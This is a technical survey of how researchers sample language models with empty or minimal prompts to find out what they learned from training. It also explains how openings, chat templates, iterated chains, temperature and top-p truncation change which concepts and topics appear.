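# Recovering what a language model has learned by unprompted sampling, and how decoding choices change the result

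## Sampling a model instead of asking it questions

In unprompted sampling, an investigator gives a large language model an empty or nearly empty prompt, lets it write, repeats this many thousands of times, and sorts the resulting texts by what they mention. The method is useful when someone wants to know what a model learned from its training data but has no list of things to check. It can reveal recurring subjects, technical terms, facts and occasionally passages copied from the training text. Two investigators who sample the same model with slightly different settings may get lists that only partly overlap, so a list is hard to interpret without knowing the settings that produced it.

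### A model as a distribution over texts

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given any sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the one to come next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, and they depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The chain rule of probability turns the single steps into a probability for a whole text of T tokens:

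P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". If a model assigns a probability of 0.05 to "The" as the first token, 0.01 to "court" after "The", and 0.2 to "held" after "The court", then the probability that a text opens with "The court held" is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2, or one in ten thousand. A special end-of-sequence token marks the end of a text, and its probability is also included in the product. So a model defines a probability distribution over texts even without a prompt.

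Sampling uses the same calculation to generate text. The software draws a first token at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it, and has the model compute the next distribution. It repeats this until it draws the end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. If nothing alters the model's probabilities, this is called ancestral sampling, and in the example about one output in ten thousand will begin "The court held". Each token drawn becomes context for the later ones, so a text can acquire a subject without a prompt. After "The court held", most continuations concern law.

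Most software alters the probabilities before drawing a token. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. Top-p keeps only the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose total probability reaches p, while top-k keeps only the k likeliest. When any of these is in use, the samples come from a different distribution than the one the model computed. A random seed fixes the sequence of random numbers used for the draws.

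A base model has gone through only the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. An assistant-trained model has been trained further on instructions and conversations, so its most likely continuation of a question is an answer. Software for assistant-trained models usually wraps the user's words in a chat template, a set of role markers and special tokens that show where each speaker's turn begins. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, left the template out when they sampled sixteen models, because in their tests it steered the output and often made it less varied. Leaving it out does not turn an assistant-trained model back into a base model, because the later training changed the weights.

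*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) distinguishes the bare model, which only predicts sequences, from the dialogue system that developers build around it. Unprompted sampling is a way to examine the bare model.

The opening text is the words, if any, that the model receives to continue. Unconditioned sampling means generating text from an empty prompt or a lone start-of-text token. Near-unconditioned sampling starts from a short opening without a topic, such as "Actually,". The sampling protocol consists of the model, the opening text, the rule for choosing tokens, the source of randomness, the length limit, the number of samples, and the rule for merging items that differ only in wording.

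### Questions, crawls and samples

The older way to find out what a model has stored is to ask it questions. In 2019 Petroni and colleagues introduced LAMA, a test that treats a language model as a database. They took facts from existing collections, wrote each as a sentence with a gap in it, and checked whether the model filled the gap correctly. *Mining the Mind* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) puts LAMA's size at about 50,000 facts. The advantages of a fixed test are that the right answers are known beforehand, two models can take the same test, and a question can elicit a fact that a model would hardly ever produce on its own.

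A test made of set questions cannot detect knowledge that its makers did not ask about. Ghosh and colleagues call this availability bias, a term from psychology for the habit of judging by whatever comes to mind. Test-makers also tend to draw on the same few databases, which makes the problem worse. Wikidata, the volunteer-edited database that accompanies Wikipedia, has no property for a person's hobbies or a thing's historical significance. When researchers let GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, choose what to state, it produced 24,000 statements about hobbies and 342,000 about historical significance.

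Asking the model for an overview of what it knows doesn't help either. Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it knew more about Chinese or Canadian entities, and it answered that it probably knew more about Chinese ones. But in statements from GPT-4.1, they counted 3.29 Canadian entities for every Chinese one.

That count came from the second approach, a crawl. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, built the first large one, GPTKB. They started with one entity, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and prompted the model for facts about him as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT). The same model then picked out the named entities among the objects, and each new entity became the subject of another prompt. The crawl went ten layers deep, took 27 hours and cost about $3,500.

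Two more crawls started from the same entity. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the crawl with GPT-4.1 for $14,136, producing the collection that *Mining the Mind* analyses. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) then used GPT-5.1 to state the facts and a smaller model to decide during the crawl whether a new name referred to a new entity, since a name like "Munich" can refer to a city or a film. The last column of the table gives the result of an automatic check of 1,000 triples against web pages.

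| Crawl | Model | Triples | Entities | Judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB (2024) | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | 31%, and 61% plausible |
| GPTKB v1.5 (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | 75.5%, and 5.0% plausible |
| GPTKB 2.0 (2026) | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | 92.8%, and 5.5% plausible |

The rise in the last column may not be due only to better models, because the checking procedure and the handling of names also changed between crawls. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) report in *GPTKB 2.0* that human checkers found 94.5% of 200 triples true, close to the automatic figure. But the automatic judge accepted only 80% when it wasn't given the short description that identifies each subject. Much of the gain over 2025 may therefore come from clearer labelling.

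GPT-4.1's 75% is also well below its 90.2% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Ghosh and colleagues take the gap as a sign that benchmarks make the model look better than it is. That seems right but incomplete, because the two figures cover different sets of facts. Examiners chose the MMLU questions, while the model's own output determined which facts were in the other sample.

Hu and colleagues argue that the choice of Vannevar Bush as the starting entity hardly matters, because general knowledge is so densely linked that New York or the Second World War is one link away from almost any entity. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested this on small crawls about ancient Babylon. Runs from ten different starting entities, some of them quite obscure, found 1,683 entities on average, compared with 1,670 for ten runs that all started from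 King Hammurabi.

The runs varied more than their totals show, though. Giordano and Razniewski compared identical reruns using Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If one run yields Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and another yields Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk, the sets share one name out of four, so the similarity is 0.25. At temperature 0, a setting meant to remove chance from the choice of tokens, the average was 0.33 for the Babylon crawls and 0.51 for crawls about companies in the German DAX share index. Part of the disagreement is only wording, as with the two names for Marduk's temple. When the researchers counted close matches in meaning, the Babylon figure rose to 0.58.

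A crawl's persistence is also a weakness, because the crawl requests facts about every entity it finds, including those the model has just made up. For the first GPTKB, GPT-4o-mini produced a series of invented characters with names such as Agent 71 and Agent 72. In the Babylon experiment, the crawl of Meta's Llama 4 Scout had produced 440,000 entities after 96 hours and was still running. They included the central bank of Iraq, founded in 1947. A crawl also misses knowledge that does not fit into triples about named entities, such as a proof technique or the layout of a legal contract.

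Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, used a looser format, having models write about 1.3 million whole encyclopedia articles from memory. Three model families overlapped on only 7.3% of the subjects they covered. Some of that difference is probably noise, given how much a single model's output varies across the Babylon reruns. A fixed test could not have detected any of the difference because it supplies the subjects.

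Unconditioned sampling also drops the starting entity and the required form. Anything the model writes counts as data, including computer code, scripture, a web address or half an exam paper. However, the investigator sees only what the model tends to produce. A fact that would come up once in a billion outputs will not appear in any realistic sample, even if the model would state it correctly when asked. The outputs are also unsorted, so somebody has to decide what counts as an item before counting anything.

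### DecompressionLM in outline

*DecompressionLM* (Hong and You, 2026) reduces the sorting problem by prompting a model for concepts from a single domain, without naming any of the concepts, which makes the sampling slightly less open. The four domains are the law covered by US bar exams, the version-control program Git, radiology, and US aviation regulations. Because the prompt names a domain, this is minimal prompting rather than unconditioned sampling. The study's two main models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, are both assistant-trained.

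For each list, the model writes 8,192 outputs, each without access to the others. Each output has at most 16 tokens, or 32 in a second series, enough for a handful of short terms. Hong and You choose tokens with a fixed schedule of evenly spread numbers instead of ordinary random draws, so the same settings reproduce the same outputs.

A program then splits each output at the line breaks and treats each line as a candidate concept. It discards the last line if the length limit cut it off, converts the rest to lower case and makes plurals singular. It then merges candidates whose spelling is at least 90% alike. The number of distinct concepts that remain under the stated protocol is the concept coverage. The program also links concepts that were next to each other in an output to form a network.

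As a last step, Hong and You took 200 law concepts from each of 21 models and searched for them in CourtListener, a database that holds most published American case law. On average, 72.2% of the concepts appeared in at least one document. The best models reached 87.9% and the worst 43.2%. The test is fairly lenient, since a phrase can occur in a court opinion without being a legal concept, and Hong and You say that it measures whether a term occurs, not whether it is correct. It does catch terms that a model has made up from legal-sounding parts.

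### Encoded, surfaced, frequent

Hong and You say they measure the knowledge a model makes accessible under one protocol, and that its stored knowledge may be much larger. There are three distinct quantities here, and treating them as the same causes much confusion.

A model's weights encode everything that some suitable prompt could bring out, but nobody can observe all of this directly. Hu and colleagues, following Petroni, note in their 2024 paper that the wording of a prompt affects the answers, so any method that relies on prompts gives only a lower bound on the facts a model holds.

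What a protocol surfaces is the set of concepts that turn up when someone runs it. Hong and You define their target as

C = { c : P(c | prompt) > ε and c is valid }

that is, all well-formed concepts whose probability after the given prompt exceeds some small threshold ε. The prompt stands inside the definition, so a different prompt has a different target set.

Generation frequency is the share f of outputs in which a concept appears. If an investigator draws N outputs independently, the chance of seeing the concept at least once is 1 − (1 − f)^N. With 8,192 outputs, a concept that appears once in a thousand outputs is almost certain to show up. The chance falls to about 56% for a concept that appears once in ten thousand, and to under 1% for one that appears once in a million. The list of observed concepts therefore can't show whether a missing concept is absent from the weights or just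 rare after that prompt.

Hong and You's comparison of compressed models shows that the number of concepts a model surfaces can change greatly while its stored knowledge stays roughly the same. Engineers often shrink a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, which is called quantization. With its original weights and the 16-token limit, Qwen2.5-7B surfaced 384 law concepts. After quantization to 4 bits by a method called AWQ, it surfaced 1,052.

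Rounding numbers is very unlikely to have taught the model any law. Hong and You suggest that the compression shifted probability towards concepts that had been too rare to appear. These counts come before the search in court records, so some of the 668 additional concepts may be spurious, but the increase is hard to reconcile with treating coverage as a measure of how much the model has stored. Another 4-bit method, GPTQ, left only 55 concepts. It may well have destroyed knowledge, or it may have made that knowledge less likely to appear in samples, and the count alone can't show which.

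Similarly, how often a model writes about a subject does not show how well it performs on that subject. Less than 0.2% of the texts that Kwon and Zou sampled from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models concerned law, the lowest share of the four model families in their study, but these models do not necessarily do worse than the others on legal benchmarks. Frequency alone also cannot determine whether a statement that a model often repeats should be called a belief.

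The output can also err in the opposite direction, by including names that don't correspond to anything the model stored as a fact. For example, Agent 72 appeared in GPTKB, most likely because Agent 71 had come before it.

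## How the opening text shapes what comes out

The opening text stays in the model's context throughout sampling, so it changes the probability of every token the model generates. An investigator who wants to see what a model writes when nobody sets a topic therefore needs an opening that favours no topic, and even a short, vague opening may favour one.

Bayes' rule shows why. The probability that a text concerns topic t, given that it begins with opening o, is

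P(t | o) = P(o | t) × P(t) / P(o)

Among texts that begin with an opening o, the share on topic t is P(t | o) = P(t) × P(o | t) / P(o), where P(t) is the topic's share of everything the model would write from an empty prompt, P(o | t) is the share of texts on that topic that begin with the opening, and P(o) is the share of all texts that begin with it. An opening leaves the topic shares unchanged only if it is equally common on every topic. In a hypothetical example, 2% of a model's texts are about medicine, and "The findings demonstrate" begins one in 1,000 medical texts but only one in 10,000 of the rest. About 17% of the texts that begin this way will then be about medicine, although the phrase doesn't mention it.

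### Thirty-six openings and sixteen models

Kwon and Zou tried to limit this problem by writing 36 openings, six in each of six styles, with no names or technical terms. The styles are conversational fillers ("Actually,"), invitations to reason ("Let's think step by step."), announcements of an unnamed subject ("I want to talk about something."), vague questions ("Shall we explore something?"), phrases that sound like the start of an academic abstract ("This study analyzes"), and punctuation marks alone.

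For every sample, their program picked one of the 36 at random and gave it to the model without a chat template. The model then generated text at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9 until it produced an end-of-sequence token or reached 4,096 tokens. Because of the top-p setting, these are not ancestral samples. They collected 16,000 samples from each of 16 models, for a total of 256,000. The models come from four families, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and range from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. All had gone through assistant training.

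When a model began repeating the same phrase, Kwon and Zou cut off the repetitive text. They then had GPT-OSS-120B, one of the sixteen models, label each text with a broad category and a narrower one, such as mathematics and topology, without giving it a list to choose from. They dropped the 3.8% of texts for which it gave no usable label. The rest included 123 categories with at least 50 texts each, such as law, cooking, archaeology and fashion, and these covered 98.6% of the data.

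The outputs were broad, but the families differed a lot. The table's last column gives the share of programming texts that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, rated as advanced or expert, which roughly means university level or competition problems.

| Family | Models | Programming and mathematics | Religion | Programming texts rated advanced or expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 2 | 51.7% | under 0.05% | 68.2% |
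| DeepSeek | 2 | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% |
| Qwen | 7 | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% |
| Llama | 5 | lowest of the four | 1.9% | 27.6% |

Programming made up 27.1% of GPT-OSS's output and mathematics 24.6%. Llama's most common category was literature (9.1%), and psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%) were also common. Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions, so Kwon and Zou suspected that its training data contained many exams.

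The families also differed within a subject. In programming, GPT-OSS wrote mostly about designing algorithms, while Llama and Qwen wrote about Python and DeepSeek about Fortran. In mathematics, GPT-OSS favoured number theory and the other three favoured algebra, much of it basic arithmetic. The difficulty ratings are less certain than the topics, because the gaps between families shrank when Gemini 2.5 Flash did the rating.

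Models within a family mostly produced similar text, with DeepSeek as the exception, but the families differed from one another. Kwon and Zou had expected the families to look alike because all of them do well at mathematics, programming and general tasks, according to *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), a summary from Together AI, where Kwon works. Kwon and Zou trained a simple classifier to guess the source of a single output from its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. It named the right family 80.4% of the time and the right model 49.6% of the time. Always guessing Qwen, the family with the most models, would get the family right about 44% of the time.

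The topic percentages depend on the labeller. To measure how much, Kwon and Zou had Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash relabel 32,768 of the texts. After the researchers merged variants such as "sport" and "sports", each pair of labellers agreed on the category for 72% to 75% of the texts, and all three agreed on 63.29%. Many disagreements were between neighbouring subjects. A Python program that solves a mathematical problem can reasonably be labelled as programming or mathematics, and a text on the border between medicine and biology could go under either.

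This much disagreement makes a difference of one or two percentage points hard to trust, but it can't explain the result for GPT-OSS. With each of the three labellers, programming and mathematics together made up more than half of that family's output. Comparing labellers was important because GPT-OSS-120B had labelled its own texts. The comparison doesn't establish that the labels are correct, though, since three language models may share the same mistakes. Kwon and Zou labelled about 100 texts by hand and concluded that people weren't reliable enough at the task to be the standard.

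### How neutral the openings are

Would other openings have given other results? Kwon and Zou divided the 36 at random into two halves, each with three openings from every style, and compared the topics that the halves produced. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no topic in common. If P and Q are the topic shares from the two halves, and M = (P + Q)/2 is their average, then

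JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where each sum runs over all topics. Over ten random divisions the mean was 0.064, with family averages between 0.053 for Llama and 0.075 for GPT-OSS. If there were only two topics, a value of this size would mean a large change, from a 65–35 split to roughly the reverse. With more than a hundred categories it can come from many small differences, and the leading categories kept nearly the same shares in both halves.

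For comparison, Kwon and Zou put the topic similarity of GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B at 0.94, a divergence of 0.06. So for this family, switching to different openings in the same styles changed the topics about as much as switching to the other model. Both changes are small, but a researcher comparing two closely related models should give them exactly the same openings.

The two halves always contained the same mix of styles, so this test doesn't measure the effect of style. When Kwon and Zou compared the styles with each other, the topics did shift. Mathematics and programming ranked highest after conversational fillers, invitations to reason and bare punctuation. Medicine and biology made up a larger share after expository openings such as "Evidence indicates that". Bayes' rule predicts this effect, because biomedical papers are full of such phrases.

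The topic distributions persist across other openings in the same styles, but Together AI's statement that they persist across different prompts is too strong as a general claim. A figure such as 27.1% programming is an equally weighted average over these 36 openings, and a set with more expository phrases would give a different average.

The comparison between families is more reliable, since every model received the same mix of openings. However, one opening in six is a phrase that people use to elicit step-by-step reasoning, and both GPT-OSS models were trained in such reasoning, so these openings might draw more mathematics from them than from a model without that training. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B had a topic similarity of 0.93, so reasoning training seems to have changed that model's topics very little.

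### What the chat template adds

A chat template contains no topic, but it indicates that a person is talking to an assistant. Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024) argue in *Prompting the Unknown*, using an idealised model of prompting, that responses vary less when a prompt gives more information about the task. Their experiments on question answering support this. A chat template should also make responses vary less, and Kwon and Zou found signs that it does.

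Models given "Let's think step by step." inside a template tended to reply with a short question about what the user wanted to think through. Assistant training rewards this response to an unclear request, but thousands of such replies are nearly useless for finding out what a model has learned.

Kwon and Zou also asked fourteen models to write a metaphor about time, first with the template and then without it, taking 50 samples from each model. With the template, most answers described time as either a river or a weaver. Without it, the models also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. Kwon and Zou judged the spread from a plot of embeddings and by reading the answers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The request also names a subject, so the result may not carry over exactly to openings without one.

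All sixteen models had finished their assistant training, and even without a template or a user, some of them produced an assistant's sign-offs, such as an offer of further help. Together AI describes the output without a template as a glimpse of the model's "learned generative prior before alignment and prompting take over", which is reasonable about prompting but not about alignment. To separate what a model learned in its first stage of training from what it learned later, an investigator would have to sample a base model and its assistant-trained version with the same openings. Kwon and Zou included no base models.

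### Five wordings of one request

Hong and You, who keep the template and name a domain, tested how much the wording of a request matters by writing five versions of their request for legal concepts. All five ask for one concept per line without explanations and tell the model to begin from any random concept. They ran each version eight times on Qwen2.5-7B, sampling 2,048 outputs of up to 16 tokens in each run. The table shows the average number of distinct concepts in a run and the average Jaccard similarity between runs of the same version.

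| First sentence of the request | Concepts per run | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate United States bar exam legal concepts as keywords." | 164.4 | 0.316 |
| "List legal concepts relevant to the United States bar examination." | 166.6 | 0.328 |
| "Produce concepts commonly appearing in United States bar exam materials." | 101.8 | 0.266 |
| "Output United States bar exam legal concepts." | 127.4 | 0.307 |
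| "Generate legal concepts studied for the United States bar exam." | 121.9 | 0.289 |

The average similarity between runs with different wordings was 0.219, compared with about 0.30 for repeated runs of one wording. For two lists of 150 concepts each, that would mean 54 shared concepts instead of 69. Changing the wording therefore reduces the overlap somewhat, but most of the disagreement is there even when the wording stays the same.

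The wording had a larger effect on the number of concepts. The second version in the table produced 64% more concepts than the third, although a lawyer would probably give the same answer to both. The phrase "commonly appearing" may steer the model towards the best-known concepts, but Hong and You did not test individual words.

They checked whether the wording affects comparisons between models by repeating their comparison of original and compressed models with three of the five wordings, for both Qwen and Llama. AWQ always produced the most concepts, followed by the original model and then GPTQ. The size of the gap was much less stable. AWQ raised Qwen's count by a factor of 2.6 with the first wording and 4.2 with the fourth, while for Llama the factor was about 1.2 with each. It seems safe to say that AWQ increased the number of concepts, but unwise to quote a factor without the wording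 that produced it.

### Sampling the user's side of the conversation

The opening can also be part of the chat template. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gave assistant-trained models only the marker that opens the user's turn. The models continued with the text that usually follows it, a user's question or instruction, and stopped at an end-of-sequence token.

Xu and colleagues wanted training data for other models, so they then sent each instruction back to the same model to get an answer. They collected 4 million instructions with answers from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3-Instruct. More than half of the instructions in the larger model's set were requests for information, and the next most common were requests for creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. The method also works with other open-weight model families, including Qwen2, Gemma-2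 and Phi-3. Adding a sentence before the user's turn is enough to steer the generated instructions, for example towards mathematics or questions in Chinese.

It is a little surprising that the method works so well, because developers often train assistant models to predict only the assistant's words, which doesn't directly teach them to write like a user. Xu and colleagues report good instructions even from such models. They suggest that the models retain an implicit memory of the instructions in their training data, but leave the question to later research. The ability may also come from the first stage of training, since web text contains many questions that people have asked each other and chatbots.

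The user-turn marker contains no words, but it signals that a message to an assistant comes next, so the samples consist of requests. This makes it useful for finding out what sort of user an assistant-trained model predicts, but Kwon and Zou's openings are much better for finding out which subjects the model writes about at length. The two sets of Llama results can't show how much difference the opening makes, because the studies used different Llama versions and sorted the texts into different kinds of categories.

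### Chains that should end up independent of their start

All the methods so far depend on finding a good opening. Another approach starts from any text and changes it step by step until the starting point no longer affects the result. Psychologists have long used such chains with people. In the game of Telephone, each player passes on what they think they heard, and after enough players the message reflects the players' expectations more than the original sentence.

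Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, sampled sentences from BERT, a 2018 Google model. BERT learned to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides, so it has no simple way to write a sentence from left to right. At each step, they hid one randomly chosen token of a sentence and replaced it with a random draw from BERT's predictions for that position. In one chain, "food was running short" became "time was running short" and then "time was running out".

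The random choice of position matters because BERT learned its predictions for different positions separately, and they may not fit together into one distribution over whole sentences. If the program visits the positions in a fixed order, the chain settles on a distribution that may depend on that order. Earlier theoretical work shows that choosing positions at random leads to a single limiting distribution.

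Yamakoshi and colleagues discarded the first 1,000 rounds of each chain and then kept one sentence in every 500 rounds, to make the sentences nearly independent. Chains could get stuck, and some repeated a single sentence for 5,000 rounds. Once a sentence contains "Papua New Guinea", for example, replacing any one of the three words almost always brings the same word back. To fix this, they gave the program a one-in-a-thousand chance per round of hiding every token and starting again.

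The 5,000 sentences kept from BERT's samples resembled its training text. The rankings of words by frequency in the samples and the training text had a correlation of 0.75, where 1 would mean identical order. A rival method that accepted or rejected each change according to a score for the whole sentence reached only 0.48. However, the 5,000 sentences contained somewhat too many nouns and too few verbs.

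Models such as GPT-4 can already produce whole texts by ancestral sampling, without a chain of this kind. Chains are useful with these models for finding out what they assume about a quantity before they see any evidence, which statisticians call a prior distribution, or prior. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, told GPT-4 the current age of a randomly chosen man and asked how long he would live. If it answered 80, for example, the program drew a new age at random between 1 and 80 and asked again in a fresh prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps each at temperature 1.

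The reasoning behind the method is as follows. Let h be the predicted lifespan, d the age in the prompt and p(h) the model's prior. Suppose that the model draws each answer at random from the posterior, the distribution it should hold after seeing the age:

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

If the lifespans h at one step follow the prior p(h), the ages d drawn from them follow p(d) = Σ_h p(d | h) p(h). The next lifespans h′ then follow Σ_d p(h′ | d) p(d) = p(h′), which is the prior again. If the chain can also reach any lifespan from any starting point, and doesn't run in a fixed cycle, the distribution of its lifespans approaches the prior wherever it starts.

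Zhu and Griffiths estimated that the chains settled within 11 steps, and within two for lifespans. GPT-4's most likely values for lifespans, film lengths and baking times matched those that psychologists had found by using the same method with people. GPT-4 was more accurate than people on the reigns of pharaohs, which people tend to overestimate.

### When a chain gives a false prior

The method depends on the model drawing its answers from the posterior, which Zhu and Griffiths call their key assumption. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows what happens when this assumption fails, using another of Zhu and Griffiths' experiments. GPT-4 saw the result of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. The program then simulated ten new flips with the predicted proportion of heads for the next round. Most chains ended near 0% or 100% heads, as if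 GPT-4 assumed that a coin nearly always lands on the same side.

Cui and Yu offer a simpler explanation. A model that always repeats the observed proportion would turn 3 heads in 10 into a prediction of 30 in 100. The simulated flips make the count drift at random until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays because every later flip lands the same way. All chains therefore end at one of the extremes, even though the model has no prior about coins. The average count across chains doesn't change, so if every chain starts with 3 heads, 30% will end at all heads and 70% at all tails.

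Starting chains from different points tests whether they reach a real prior, because only chains that do will end in the same distribution from every start. Cui and Yu ran this test on six models at temperature 1. With coin flips, GPT-4o-mini failed, and its results followed the formula for a model that only repeats the proportion. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B passed, and their distributions did not pile up at both extremes. The two Claude models' distributions centred on a fair coin. All six models passed in the lifespan task.

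However, reaching the same result from every start doesn't prove that the result reflects what the model has learned. GPT-4o's coin chains always ended at 100% heads, but Cui and Yu found that the model avoids predicting zero heads, so a chain can get stuck only at 100%. They attribute the result to the procedure, not to any assumption about biased coins. They did not test the original GPT-4, so its coin result could have either explanation. Zhu and Griffiths started their coin chains at 30%, 50% and 70% heads. These starts average 50%, so a model that only repeats the proportion it is given would also produce two roughly equal peaks.

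In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence, then rephrase the result, and so on for 50 rounds. When decoding always picked the most likely token, the chains soon fell into short loops. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Random sampling at temperature 0.7 delayed the repetition and produced many more distinct sentences, but their number still depended on the first sentence. In GPT-4o-mini's chains from book summaries, those with longer first sentences tended to have more variety (correlation 0.64).

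Geng and colleagues point out that the starting sentence is certain to stop influencing such a chain only if every starting point leads into the same set of sentences and the chain doesn't cycle with a fixed period. Neither condition is guaranteed for a language model. The first is especially doubtful when the model is instructed to rephrase, since a faithful paraphrase of a sentence about a prologue keeps that topic.

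### Which models this covers

In these studies, researchers used bare openings or a lone user-turn marker to sample only BERT and assistant-trained models with open weights. Kwon and Zou's sixteen models date from 2024 and 2025, and the results may not hold for newer models, even in the same four families.

Open weights let an investigator control every token the model receives. With a closed model, the user normally sends messages to the provider, whose software assembles the final input. Kwon and Zou excluded closed models because a provider may add hidden instructions or process the output before returning it. Zhu and Griffiths, like Cui and Yu, ran their chains on closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but with ordinary system and user messages. None of these studies sampled a closed model without a template, so they don't show whether an outsider can do this with today's commercial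 models.

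## How temperature and truncation remove rare concepts

The rule for choosing tokens can greatly change how many concepts turn up, even with the same model and opening text. Common settings make likely tokens more likely and remove unlikely ones. This usually improves a chatbot's answers, but it also removes some of the rare concepts an investigator hopes to find.

### The formulas

Suppose the model gives token i the probability pᵢ. Sampling at temperature T replaces this with

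pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Software gets the same result by dividing the model's raw scores, called logits, by T before converting them to probabilities. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5, a token that was ten times as likely as another becomes a hundred times as likely.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that temperature never reduces a probability to exactly zero. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software that offers this setting usually uses greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026).

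Top-k and top-p are both forms of truncation. They select a set S of tokens, give every other token a probability of zero, and scale up the rest so that they sum to 1:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ / Σ_{j in S} pⱼ if i is in S, and 0 otherwise

Top-k sampling always keeps k tokens in the set S. Top-p sampling adds tokens to S from most to least likely until their total probability reaches p, so S is small when the model puts most of the probability on a few tokens and large when the probability is spread over many.

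### An example with five concepts

Imagine a model that can name only five concepts, each a single token, with the probabilities in the second column.

| Concept | Ancestral sampling | Temperature 0.7 | Top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.620 | 0.526 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.230 | 0.263 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.081 | 0.126 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.045 | 0.084 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.023 | 0 |
| Chance of missing E in 100 draws | 0.6% | 10% | 100% |

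The first four concepts have a total probability of 0.95, which is above 0.9, so top-p removes E. Temperature 0.7 cuts E's probability by more than half. The last row is (1 − f)^100, where f is the probability of E.

More sampling can make up for a low temperature. About 220 draws at temperature 0.7 bring the chance of missing E back down to 0.6%, but no number of draws will produce E under top-p 0.9.

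When a protocol uses both temperature and top-p, their order can change which tokens are kept. If the program applies temperature 0.7 first, the combined probability of A, B and C rises to 0.93, so top-p 0.9 removes D as well as E. If it truncates first, it keeps D. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) mainly applies temperature first but notes that llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer, truncates first by default. The order doesn't affect which tokens top-k keeps, because temperature doesn't change their ranking.

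A temperature above 1 would bring out more rare concepts if the model's vocabulary contained only concepts, but it also makes nonsensical tokens more likely. Suppose 1% of the probability is spread evenly over 10,000 nonsensical tokens, and the five concepts share the other 99% in the same proportions as before. At temperature 1.5, the nonsense rises from 1% to 39% of draws, while E rises only from 4.95% to 5.2%. Flattening the distribution raises the probability of the least likely tokens by the largest factor, and there are far more of those than there are rare concepts. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) proposes changing how models are trained instead of raising the temperature.

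### Names made of several tokens

Most names and technical terms take several tokens, and the model has to produce all of them, so the effects of temperature on each token multiply. If a name needs two tokens, each as likely as E, it appears in 0.25% of outputs under ancestral sampling and in about 0.05% at temperature 0.7. The chance that it never appears in 2,048 outputs rises from 0.6% to about 33%.

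With truncation, a single unlikely token is enough to remove a whole name. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) gives an example from GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model. When a document starts with "Donald", the model assigns a probability of 0.96 to "Trump" as the next word. Top-p 0.95 then removes every other continuation, so the model can't write about Donald Duck in such a document. After "My name", the model gives "is" a probability of 0.96, and the same setting removes "was".

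Top-p can delete a token whose probability is almost 1 − p. For top-p 0.95, that is almost 5%, which is high for a single token in a vocabulary of about 50,000.

As a result, truncation can remove one concept and keep another with the same overall probability. Suppose "Donald" starts one output in a hundred and "Duck" follows it one time in a hundred, so that "Donald Duck" starts one output in 10,000. A name with four tokens, each one of ten equally likely choices, also starts one output in 10,000. Top-p 0.95 can remove "Donald Duck", but it keeps the other name because all ten choices are needed to reach 0.95 at each step. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) makes the general point that rules applied token by token don't usually sample the most probable whole sequences.

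*Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) has a measure for this loss, called sequence-level recall:

recall = valid sequences whose every token survives the cut / all valid sequences

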